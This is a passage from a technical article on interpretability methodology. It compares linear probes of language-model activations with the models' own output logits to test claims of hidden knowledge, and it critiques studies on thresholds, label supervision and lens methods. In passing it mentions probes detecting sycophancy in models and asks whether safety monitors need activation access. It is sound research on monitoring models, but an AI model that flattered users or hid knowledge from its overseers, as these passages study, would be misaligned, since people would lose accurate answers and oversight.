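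Now suppose the same eight margins are distributed differently, so that the true statements have margins of 4.1, 3.2, 2.6 and 0.9. The accuracy is still 50%, but the true statement has the larger margin in only 8 of the 16 pairs. The AUC is therefore 0.5, which means the margin ranks true statements above false ones no better than chance. Even here, a threshold of 2.3 gets five of the eight right, or 62.5%, because it was picked to suit these eight cases. The threshold therefore has to be chosen using different examples from those it is tested on. If the experimenter knows that half the statements are true, the median margin can serve as the threshold without any labels.

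Real models make this error too. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found it in a small Qwen3 model, which the next section describes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a similar case for an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On a yes-or-no task about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. The paper also reports that changing the prompt's wording affects AUC much less than accuracy. One would expect this if the wording mostly shifts all the margins up or down together.

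### Reading verdicts on vulnerable code

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, compared how well several readings of a model distinguish a function with a security flaw from its repaired version. Wiryadi trained linear probes on five open-weight models, using pairs with four types of flaw, and the main test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the flawed function gets the higher risk score, so chance is 50% and the choice of threshold doesn't affect it.

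The written verdicts were almost useless, because the models wrote the same word for both functions in 72% to 97% of cases. The logits still differed between the two functions. The table gives win rates in percent, with the model's output read from the "Yes" and "No" logits.

| Model | No examples | Few examples | Chain of thought | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.8 | 44.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
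| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 33.6 | 35.4 | 44.7 | 60.8 |
| Devstral-Small | 48.6 | 45.6 | 53.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.3 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 63.4 |

The probe leads in every row, but its lead over chain-of-thought prompts, which let the model reason in writing first, is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. With 147 pairs, each win rate has a standard error of about four percentage points.

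DeepSeek-Coder's 33.6% is oddly far below chance. Wiryadi counts ties as errors, so many ties could explain it. If there were few ties, the model consistently rated the repaired function as riskier, and reversing the sign of its margin would give about 66%, which is more than the probe achieved.

On functions with the same four types of flaw as the training data, the study compares accuracies instead. The probes score 72% to 77% and the prompted answers 49% to 52%, a larger gap. The probes had a fitted threshold in this comparison, so part of the gap may have the same cause as the 50% in the eight-case example.

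Wiryadi compared the probe with each model's best prompt but chose that prompt on the test pairs, which favours the model. It is fairer to choose the prompt on validation data, as one would choose the probe's layer and penalty. Chain of thought also gives the model more computation than the single pass that the probe reads. The comparison should still include it if the claim is that the model can't express something, because the reasoning and the answer that follows are both output.

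### Giving the model the probe's labels

Even when a model's output is read well, the model has not received the labels used to train the probe. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B to recognize high-stakes conversations, using synthetic examples. On conversations from other sources, the same model had a higher AUC when prompted than the probes did. Once the probes' training data included labelled conversations from those sources, they had the higher AUC. The model and layer were the same in both comparisons, so whether the layer appeared to contain more information than the output depended on the probes' training data.

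The easiest remedy is to put labelled examples in the prompt, train a probe on the same examples, and repeat this for several random draws. The model and the probe then receive the same information, but they may not use it equally well. A prompt has room for perhaps a few dozen examples, and the model has to infer the rule from them without any change to its weights. In Wiryadi's table, adding a few examples changed the win rate by three points or less for four of the five models.

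Fine-tuning can use all the labels but, as noted earlier for LoRA, it can also change the representations. A fine-tuned model that matches the probe therefore doesn't show that the original model encoded the answers but didn't output them. The experimenter can keep the probed representation fixed by freezing the network up to the probed layer and fine-tuning only the layers above it. The upper layers then act as a large, pretrained classifier applied to that representation.

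Another option is to leave the model alone and train the same probe on its final layer. To see what this isolates, write z for the final representation after the last normalization step. In most transformers, each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, so the margin is one too:

m = (w_Yes − w_No) · z

Here w_Yes and w_No are the output weights for the two words. A forced choice is therefore a linear probe on the final layer, with weights left over from the model's own training and a threshold of zero. Fitting the threshold frees one number, and training a probe on z frees the rest. This makes it possible to split the gap between a middle-layer probe and the model's answers into steps, as in this invented example:

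| Reading | Weights | Threshold | Accuracy | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free text | Model's own | None | 58% | |
| Forced choice | Model's own | Zero | 64% | 6 |
| Margin with fitted threshold | Model's own | Fitted | 79% | 15 |
| Probe on the final layer | Fitted | Fitted | 86% | 7 |
| Probe on a middle layer | Fitted | Fitted | 88% | 2 |

A study that reported only the first and last rows would show a 30-point gap, but only 2 of those points depend on the choice of layer. The 7 points from fitted weights are harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned the annotators' criteria from the labels, or the final layer may contain information that the model's own output weights don't capture.

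The two probes must read the same token position and, as in a comparison with an untrained network, be tuned equally. Here only one probe can be trained on different layers, so the experimenter should use validation data to choose the middle layer.

### Prompting and probing ChatGPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, ran a comparison of this kind at OpenAI on an earlier version of ChatGPT-4o. The whole-model score was the AUC of the margin between "Yes" and "No", with no examples in the prompt. There were four tasks:

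| Task | Positive test cases | Negative test cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the passage contain harassment? | 149 | 373 |
| Does it contain violence? | 222 | 300 |
| Is the model's answer to a factual question correct? | 1,013 | 1,017 |
| Is the film review positive? | 871 | 835 |

The probes were logistic regressions on the layer that had worked best, about 75% of the way through the network. One kind read the last token of the passage alone. Another, the prompted probe, read the last token after the passage and a yes-or-no question about it. A third used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This probe took each feature's highest value across all the tokens.

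The prompted probe is the fairest to compare with the margin, because in both cases the model is asked an explicit question about the passage. With a plain probe, the model isn't asked the question, so the result also depends on whether it represents the property without being asked. Prompted probes outperformed plain ones, especially with few training examples.

The model's own margin was a strong baseline, but all three kinds of probe could beat it with enough training data. Their lead was largest on the factual questions. Tillman and Mossing had collected five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Every answer to a given question therefore has the same label, so a probe can do well by recognizing what sort of question the model tends to get right, without checking the answer. A probe can do this even though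 no question appears in both the training and the test set, because that separation only rules out memorizing individual questions. Training a probe on the question alone would show how much of the lead comes from recognizing the sort of question.

Putting 1 to 32 labelled examples in the prompt didn't improve the model's score on any task, and more examples tended to lower its scores on harassment and violence. The passages in those two tasks often run to hundreds of tokens, and the paper suggests that the long prompts may have been the problem. Few-shot prompting therefore didn't make up for the missing supervision here, but a failed few-shot prompt is only weak evidence that labels don't matter.

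The study also tested a method that finds a direction in the activations without labels, using the main axis along which pairs of examples differ. It used labels only to decide which end of the axis means "Yes". This method never beat the margin, so the probe lost its advantage when the two had nearly equal supervision.

A classifier that combined the prompted probe's score with the margin did no better than the better of the two alone, so the two seem to carry much the same information. Tillman and Mossing think their whole-model score is too low, because they put little effort into the prompts and didn't let the model reason first. They also didn't fine-tune the model. They mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

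### Probes and fine-tuning on 5,000 examples

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, added the missing comparison with fine-tuning. Their models chose the better of two options, such as the more coherent summary or the more sensible ending to a story. The tasks came from three datasets on text quality and three on common sense.

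To train the probe, the researchers ended the prompt once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2", and saved the last layer's activations at the final token of each version. They took the centred difference between the two vectors, as Canavan and colleagues did, and trained a logistic regression on it. For the whole model, they compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" and averaged the results over both orders of the options. Averaging cancels any constant bias toward one position. If the margin is s + c, where s depends on the options and c is a constant bias toward "1", swapping the options gives −s + c, and the averaged answer depends only on the sign of s. A threshold misplaced by c therefore can't explain the results.

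They then fine-tuned three Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) on 5,000 examples, the same number as the probes. They fine-tuned each model twice, once with LoRA and once by adjusting all the weights. The probes beat both versions at every size, on both groups of tasks. The gap was large for text quality and smaller for common sense.

This is good evidence that a probe can make better use of 5,000 labels than one fine-tuning recipe. The fine-tuned models saw each example only once, and more passes or other settings might have helped them. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to outperform probes when there is more data. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters tended to outperform the probes on the 70-billion-parameter model, although it was trained on the same synthetic data as the probes.

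The probes read the last layer, so their lead over the prompted model can't come from reading an earlier one. Maiya and colleagues also trained probes at every layer of several models on a separate dataset of chatbot answers. Accuracy rose until 40% to 50% of the way through the layers, then stayed level up to the last layer, with an F1 of roughly 0.8 at best. A middle-layer probe would therefore have beaten the prompted model on this dataset too, and a reader who saw only that comparison could have wrongly concluded that the later layers had lost the information.

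The comparison is still not fully equal. The probe reads the activations at the token "1" or "2", when the proposed choice is already part of the text, whereas the model's probabilities come from the position before it. The probes also learned something specific to each dataset from the labels. On Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained with labels from a dataset about the order of events scored an F1 of 0.58 on the quality of summaries. An unsupervised probe from the same dataset, which used the main axis of variation in the differences, scored 0.76.

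The unsupervised probes beat prompting in all but one of the comparisons between models, which contradicts Tillman and Mossing's result for ChatGPT-4o. The tasks and the method of building the vectors differed, and ChatGPT-4o may be better than the open models at putting its judgement into its output. Each new model and task therefore needs its own comparison between a label-free probe and the margin.

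### Decoding a middle layer with the model's own output weights

The final-layer probe equalizes supervision by training on labels, as the middle-layer probe does. Another way to equalize it is to use no labels and read the middle layer with the model's own output weights.

In most transformers, each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. If R is the sum of all the updates after layer l, and U is the matrix of output weights, then

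final logits = U · Norm(h_l + R)

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, leaves out R:

logit lens = U · Norm(h_l)

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the network had stopped at layer l. The method needs no training and works reasonably well on GPT-2. But later layers may represent the same information differently, and then the output weights decode layer l incorrectly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and of a small OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token.

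They also measured how far the logit lens's average distribution over the vocabulary was from the model's. The difference was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. A logit-lens margin can therefore have a large offset of its own, which is another reason to score it by AUC.

The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, a matrix A and a vector b:

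tuned lens = U · Norm(A h_l + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b on ordinary text to make the lens's next-token probabilities match the model's final ones. This greatly reduced the bias and made the predictions more accurate.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) classes both lenses and linear probes as linear readouts. They have a similar form apart from the normalization step, but probes and the tuned lens are trained on different targets. A probe is trained on the correct answers to the task and can become better at it than the model. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, right or wrong, and its training doesn't reward extracting anything else. It should be trained on general text, because if its training prompts came from the task, it would learn to reproduce the model's mistakes on that task.

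To use either lens on a yes-or-no question, the experimenter computes the margin between the lens's logits for the two words at layer l. If this margin has a higher AUC than the output margin, labels can't be the reason, since neither margin was fitted to them. Belrose and colleagues found a comparable effect when they put examples with wrong labels in the prompt. In three models, the tuned lens's accuracy on a sentence-comparison task peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The later layers may have been following the misleading examples, so low accuracy at the last layer doesn't show that the models couldn't do the task.

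A low lens score is weak evidence that a layer lacks information. The layer may encode the property in a form that does not yet make the word "Yes" more likely, and a probe trained on labels can still detect it.

### What each comparison holds equal

In the table, "labels" means the labelled examples of the task that a reading learns from.

| Comparison | Holds equal | Leaves unequal |
| --- | --- | --- |
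| Middle-layer probe and free text | Test cases | Labels, threshold, answer format, layer |
| Middle-layer probe and forced choice | Test cases, set of allowed answers | Labels, threshold, layer |
| Middle-layer probe and output margin, both by AUC | Metric; no threshold on either side | Labels, layer |
| Middle-layer probe and margin with a fitted threshold, both by accuracy | Metric, fitted threshold | Labels used to fit the weights, layer |
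| Truth probe and the model's probability that the same answer is true | Question and proposed answer | Labels, layer |
| Probe and few-shot prompt with the same examples | Labels | How well each can learn from them, layer |
| Probe and fine-tuned model | Labels | Number of trained weights, the model itself |
| Probe and fine-tuning of only the layers above it | Labels, probed representation | Size and pretraining of the classifier |
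| Middle-layer probe and final-layer probe | Labels, kind of probe, threshold | Layer |
| Final-layer probe and margin with a fitted threshold | Layer, threshold | Labels used to fit the weights |
| Lens margin at a middle layer and output margin, both by AUC | No labels on either side, same answer words | Layer, errors of the lens |

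## Testing the claim that a model knows more than it says

A probe that beats a model's output may have found knowledge that the model doesn't express. That depends on how the output was scored, and on what the probe and the output score each learned from labels. The main studies of this claim differ a good deal on both points.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the claim. A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method ranks answers about those facts better than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

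A measured gap is neither an upper nor a lower limit on hidden knowledge. No study can try every external method, and an output score that nobody tried might close the gap. A better probe might widen it.

Villuri and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a model expresses a property only to the extent that its written answer predicts that property. A model that always answers "yes" therefore expresses nothing, even if its logits rank true statements far above false ones. Its knowledge can count as hidden under this definition but not under Gekhman and colleagues', which treats the logits as part of the output.

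### Ranking the answers to one question

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by how well a method ranks different answers to the same question. For a question and a scoring method S,

K = (correct-incorrect pairs in which S is higher for the correct answer) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording. A stricter version, K*, equals 1 when K = 1 and 0 otherwise.

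One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gekhman and colleagues scored six answers with Gemma 2 9B. The generation probability is the product of the answer's token probabilities, and the per-token version is their geometric mean, which removes the penalty for longer answers. P(True) is the model's probability that a proposed answer is correct, calculated here from the probabilities it gives the letters "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect.

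| Answer | Correct? | Generation probability | Per-token probability | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
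| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" beats three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. The per-token version moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which costs one pair. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" beats three incorrect answers and "Volvo" beats two. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a failure. (AUC usually counts a tie as half, which would give 5.5/8 here.)

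K measures only the order of the scores, and the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. But all its scores are below 0.5, so with the usual threshold it would reject every answer, including the two correct ones.

The study covered Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 test questions for each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author, because such facts have a single answer that is hard to guess. For every question, Gekhman and colleagues generated one answer by taking the most probable token at each step, and sampled 1,000 more. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, then labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. Based on 1,080 answers they checked by hand, the researchers estimate that over 99% of its labels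 were right.

The probe was a logistic regression on the activations after the model had read the question and a proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They were concerned that a probe also trained on questions the model had answered incorrectly would learn to recognize which questions the model can answer. The probes on ChatGPT-4o in the previous section could have succeeded in that way. Recognizing those questions would not raise K, because K compares only answers to the same question.

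The probe had a higher average K than every external method for all twelve combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. Its lead over the best external method averaged 40% overall, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative figures, so a 40% lead could mean a K of 0.70 compared with 0.50.

P(True) was the best external method in all twelve cases. For Llama, the probe beat the two generation probabilities by much more than it beat P(True), so without P(True) the study would have reported far more hidden knowledge in that model.

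### Correct answers missing from 1,000 samples

Gekhman and colleagues report that for 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never generated a correct answer. The share falls to 7.2% if the reference answer must also have a generation probability below 1%.

This is good evidence that models can fail to generate answers that a probe of their activations ranks first. It is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the researchers compared the probe with the generation probability and not with P(True). An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a very low generation probability, so that score is very unlikely to have ranked it first. P(True) might have ranked the answer first for some of these questions, in which case the model's output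 would contain the knowledge.

Chance also plays a part, since a random ranking puts the correct answer first about 5% of the time when a question has 20 different incorrect answers. The probe may also have learned to favour well-formed names, such as the added reference answers. In its training data, each correct answer matched the reference answer, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely and often odd text more common.

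A placebo would test whether the probe is responding to the form of the reference answers rather than their correctness. For each question, the experimenter takes the reference answer to a different question of the same type, such as another author's name, and adds it to the candidates as a wrong answer. If the probe ranks these wrong answers first nearly as often as the correct ones, it is responding to their form.

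Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers. Its choices were correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model's single answer and 22.3% for choosing by generation probability. The probe's accuracy rose to 32.0% when they added the reference answer to the candidates wherever it was missing. They didn't include P(True) in this comparison either, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires access to the activations.

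### A model that always answers "yes"

Villuri and colleagues studied a task in which the correct answers are certain. Each model received a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, and output whether the conclusion follows. They used 30 logical structures, each worded for 20 topics. Half of the 1,200 test cases are valid, and the other half have a conclusion with one change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation. They always tested the probe on structures that were not in its training data.

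| Reading of Qwen3 | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The smallest model answered "yes" every time, and its margins were on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A single threshold, fitted on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one, raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. The probe reached 89.8%, so the threshold accounts for 31 of the 40 points between the model's accuracy and the probe's.

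Setting the threshold at the median margin, which needs no labels, worked equally well. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the cases stayed in a similar order (rank correlation of 0.79).

The pattern held across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels. Accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the AUC of the margin changed much less. The drop in free-text accuracy at 8B has a different cause, since 113 of the 1,200 written answers contained neither "yes" nor "no".

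The probe's remaining lead is 0.076 on the smallest model and almost nothing on the larger two. The choice of a middle layer probably explains little of the 0.076. Villuri and colleagues report that the probe's AUC levels off at 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16 onwards. If it stays there up to the last layer, a final-layer probe would do about as well as the layer 18 probe they used, and most of the lead would come from fitting the probe's weights to labels.

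The researchers also looked at the 82 cases that the 4B model got wrong. The probe got 52 of them (63.4%) right. Overall, however, it was right in only about 22 more cases than the model, so it must have been wrong in about 30 cases where the model was right. A study that counts the cases only the probe got right should always report how many only the model got right.

### How much of the signal depends on the premises

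An invalid conclusion may look odd by itself, so a probe could detect it without any logic. Villuri and colleagues tested this by comparing the probe with two baselines. A score based on word overlap between the conclusion and the premises had an AUC of 0.759, and a classifier on the output of a general-purpose text encoder had 0.642. The probe scored well above both. It also reached 0.897 on 73 invalid conclusions built from the same words as the valid ones, apart from a few verb endings.

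Removing the premises lowered the probe's AUC from 0.962 to 0.817, and replacing them with premises from another case lowered it to 0.828. Much of the signal therefore comes from the conclusion alone. For negated conclusions, the AUC was 0.933 even without premises, perhaps because a negated sentence often sounds less plausible. When the change only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them.

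The headline figures mostly describe the easier cases, because 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions differ by a negation. It would help to know the margin's AUC without premises too, because the margin may also depend partly on plausibility. If so, the 81% overstates how much logic reaches the output.

A second task removes plausibility as a cue. An ant moves along a grid, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. The false positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so the statement alone doesn't indicate whether it is true, and a probe scored exactly 0.500 when the path was left out. On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little signal for either to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

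On these short paths, the margin is only 0.087 above chance, less than half the probe's 0.204. In the logic task, it has more than 80% of the probe's advantage over chance. Villuri and colleagues describe the maze result as a small version of the same pattern. It seems more important than that, because the maze has the best control for surface cues, and most of what the probe finds there is missing from the margin. However, the result comes from only one small model with a weak signal, and the probe again had labels that the margin lacked.

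An answer's surface features are hardest to control when the model writes the answer itself. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and then trained probes to predict which were correct. When they labelled the conclusions by matching keywords, a classifier on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, had an AUC of 0.870, and the probe had 0.856. With labels from two language-model judges, the feature classifier beat the 4B model's probe by 12 to 13 points. The models' wrong answers were often fragments, which are easy to recognize without the activations.

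Orgad and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) that models sometimes encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. According to Villuri and colleagues, Orgad's team probed the tokens that contain the answer. Gekhman and colleagues add that the team used a probe to choose among 30 generated answers. If a correct answer is among the 30, the model has already given it once, so the result shows hidden knowledge only if no output score can pick it out equally well. The baselines to run would be P(True) and a classifier on the text of the same 30 answers.

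Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their results support this for their logic task but can't show whether it holds in other studies. Their paper is a preprint, both tasks are synthetic and in English, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters.

### What a threshold can't explain

The threshold explanation does not apply to *Inside-Out*. Like AUC, K depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting the scores of all answers to a question by the same amount leaves K unchanged. K stays the same even if the shift differs between questions, which would affect an AUC computed over all questions together. Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their probe with the model's output probabilities, including the probability it assigns to a proposed answer being correct.

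Gekhman and colleagues' results should therefore be compared with the lead that remains in Villuri and colleagues' AUC figures. That lead is about 9% of the margin's AUC for the smallest model and 1% at 8B, while Gekhman and colleagues found 14% to 57% in models close to 8B. The tasks may explain much of the difference. The logic task's prompt contains everything the model needs, while rare facts about record labels have to come from the model's weights. The two studies also used different models and measures, so the contrast doesn't show that either result is wrong.

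However, Gekhman and colleagues may have underestimated the external methods, because their P(True) used only one prompt, with letters as labels. Villuri and colleagues found that letter labels can reverse a model's ranking. When "B" meant that the premises support the conclusion and "A" that they don't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, an almost perfectly reversed ranking that no choice of threshold can fix. Gekhman and colleagues used "A" for correct, which is probably easier for a model, and P(True) clearly worked better than the other output scores. A prompt that asks for "yes" or "no" might still have worked better, particularly for Gemma, where the gap was largest.

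The other weakness in both studies is that the probes were trained on labelled examples, while the output scores they were compared with were not. Gekhman and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping the facts in the training and test questions separate. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The probe therefore can't have learned the tested facts from its labels. It can still have learned which activations go with correct answers, which would give it an advantage over the fixed output scores.

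The probe also did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000. This shows that it had enough labels, but doesn't show how well it would have done without any.

Labels can't improve the K of a single output score, because rescaling the score doesn't change the order of the answers, except by reversing it. But they can help combine several scores. For example, one could train a logistic regression on the two generation probabilities, P(True), and answer length, using the same 2,000 questions as the probe. This would still be an external method under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, and comparing its K with those of the single scores would show part of the benefit of labels.

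### How much do the labels explain?

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models represent what kind of tool a request calls for. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether the information has to be processed, and whether the request changes anything in the world, as a booking does. They trained linear probes on the last prompt token of 1,600 requests and compared them with the same models' written classifications. The prompt for the written classifications contained definitions and four examples.

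They also trained text classifiers on the same 1,600 labels. The table gives the percentage of 920 test requests for which each method got all three labels right. The text classifier in the table is the best of the three they tried and uses sequences of words and characters.

| Model | Model's own answers | Text classifier | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 | 86.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.7 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
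| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5 | 86.0 | 94.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.4 | 86.0 | 92.5 |

Choo and colleagues report that probes outperform the models' own answers by 25 to 38 points, and they interpret this gap as information that the models hold but don't reliably express. But the text classifier closes 65% to 83% of the gap without reading the models' activations, so it can't be detecting unexpressed information in them. Most of the gap could therefore come from the probes learning the labelling scheme. The probes outperform the text classifier by only 6.5 to 8.8 points.

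The results for the three labels support the same conclusion. For Llama, the probe led by 18.5 points on whether a request needs outside information, but by only 1.2 points on whether it changes anything. For the second label, the prompt explicitly told the model to go by the verbs in the request, so "Find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user means to book a room later. It is much harder to describe in a prompt what a model should be expected to know without looking it up, and four examples can't cover all eight combinations of labels.

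The probes pick up more than the wording of the requests. On 220 requests with misleading phrases, they got all three labels right in 58% to 62% of cases, compared with at most 39% for the text classifiers. This comparison is evidence about the models' representations, but it doesn't include the models' own answers. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that their probes were supervised while the models were only prompted, and that other prompts or training might have produced better answers.

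Multiple-choice tests give similar results. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same activations. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. To limit the models' preferences for certain options, the researchers tried 32 prompt formats, kept the one with the most balanced answers, and showed each question's options in several orders. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent and the knowledge probe's lead in points.

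| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's lead | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 | 21.3 | 56.7 | 19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 | 9.3 | 59.9 | 29.3 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic word problems) | 47.8 | 2.5 | 32.6 | 4.1 |
| MMLU Humanities | 59.9 | 2.6 | 58.6 | 3.4 |
| MMLU STEM | 65.2 | 0.2 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 0.2 |

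The lead nearly disappears on most tests of ordinary knowledge, where one might expect hidden knowledge to show up. It is largest on tests where a probe can learn from the labels a general rule about which answers count as correct. The right answer to about half of the BBQ questions, for example, is that the text doesn't contain enough information. Llama chose this option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probe chose it in 38% to 51%.

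Park and colleagues suspect that the model is biased toward definite answers and that this bias overrides information it has. The probe may also have learned from its labels that "undetermined" is often correct. One could test this by fitting a constant on the probe's training data and adding it to the model's score for "undetermined", wherever that option appears in the list. If the constant closes most of the gap between the model and the probe, the explanation is much like the one for the model that always answered "yes".

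The prediction probe is a useful addition. It often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy, so a linear probe can read that choice from the activations. But it isn't the missing baseline, because its labels are the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. It therefore can't show how well the output would do after learning from the correct answers.

Park and colleagues also compared the two probes' directions and found them nearly perpendicular in the later layers, with an average angle close to the 88.7° between random directions. Across eight tests, the angle in Llama was larger where the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more often (rank correlation 0.976). For Qwen, the correlation was 0.619 and not significant.

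Some of this correlation comes from the labels themselves. The two probes have the same label whenever the model is right, which is 91% of the time for Qwen on ARC-Challenge and 33% for Llama on GSM8k. Probes with more similar labels should have more similar directions, whether or not the model stores knowledge separately from its choices. The angle also needs a baseline at the lower end, such as the angle between two knowledge probes trained on different halves of the data. Both would be trained to predict the same thing, but noise alone could make the angle between them large.

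Finally, the researchers changed the activations so that the prediction probe's scores matched those of the knowledge probe. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's own 76.3%. The change carries the labelled probe's answer into the model, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had this answer before the probe learned from the labels. (A later section covers what such interventions can show.)

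### What would establish hidden knowledge

To show hidden knowledge, a middle-layer probe has to beat the best output score available, on facts it hasn't seen, when both have had the same help. A study could do this as follows:

1. Collect correct and incorrect answers that look alike, and rank them within each question.
2. Read the output in several ways, with different wordings and answer labels, and use validation data to choose among them.
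3. Train an output-based classifier on the probe's labels.
4. Train a text classifier on the same labels, and add placebo answers that are wrong but have the same form as the correct ones.
5. Compare the middle-layer probe with the best of these baselines, and repeat the comparison on other models and sets of facts.

For the third step, a probe on the final layer is a stronger choice than a classifier on a few output scores. It also turns out to be an external method if Gekhman and colleagues' definition is taken literally. Let z be the final representation, U the matrix of output weights, and p the model's probabilities for the next token. In most transformers,

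log p = Uz − c

where c is the same number for every token. A linear probe on z computes w·z plus a constant. Now choose one weight aᵢ for each token in the vocabulary so that Uᵀa = w and the weights add up to zero. Then

Σ aᵢ log pᵢ = a·(Uz) − c Σ aᵢ = w·z

Such weights almost always exist, because a vocabulary has at least tens of thousands of tokens and z has only a few thousand numbers. Anyone with the complete list of next-token probabilities can therefore compute the final-layer probe's score without seeing any activations. Under this definition, a middle-layer probe shows hidden knowledge only if it also beats the final-layer probe.

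Probe scores levelled off well before the last layer in both Maiya and colleagues' study of preferences and Villuri and colleagues' logic task. On tasks like these, a probe on a middle layer is likely to score only slightly higher than one on the last layer. The difference could be larger for the rare facts in *Inside-Out*.

A final-layer probe may be too strict a baseline, since hardly anyone reads a model's output this way, so a claim that a model knows more than it says should state what access to the output it assumes. Knowledge missing from a model's written answers can still be present in its "yes" and "no" logits, and knowledge missing from those two logits can be present in the full list of probabilities. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot will tell users the truth cares about the written answers, but the comparison with the full list matters more for deciding whether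 a monitor needs access to the activations.

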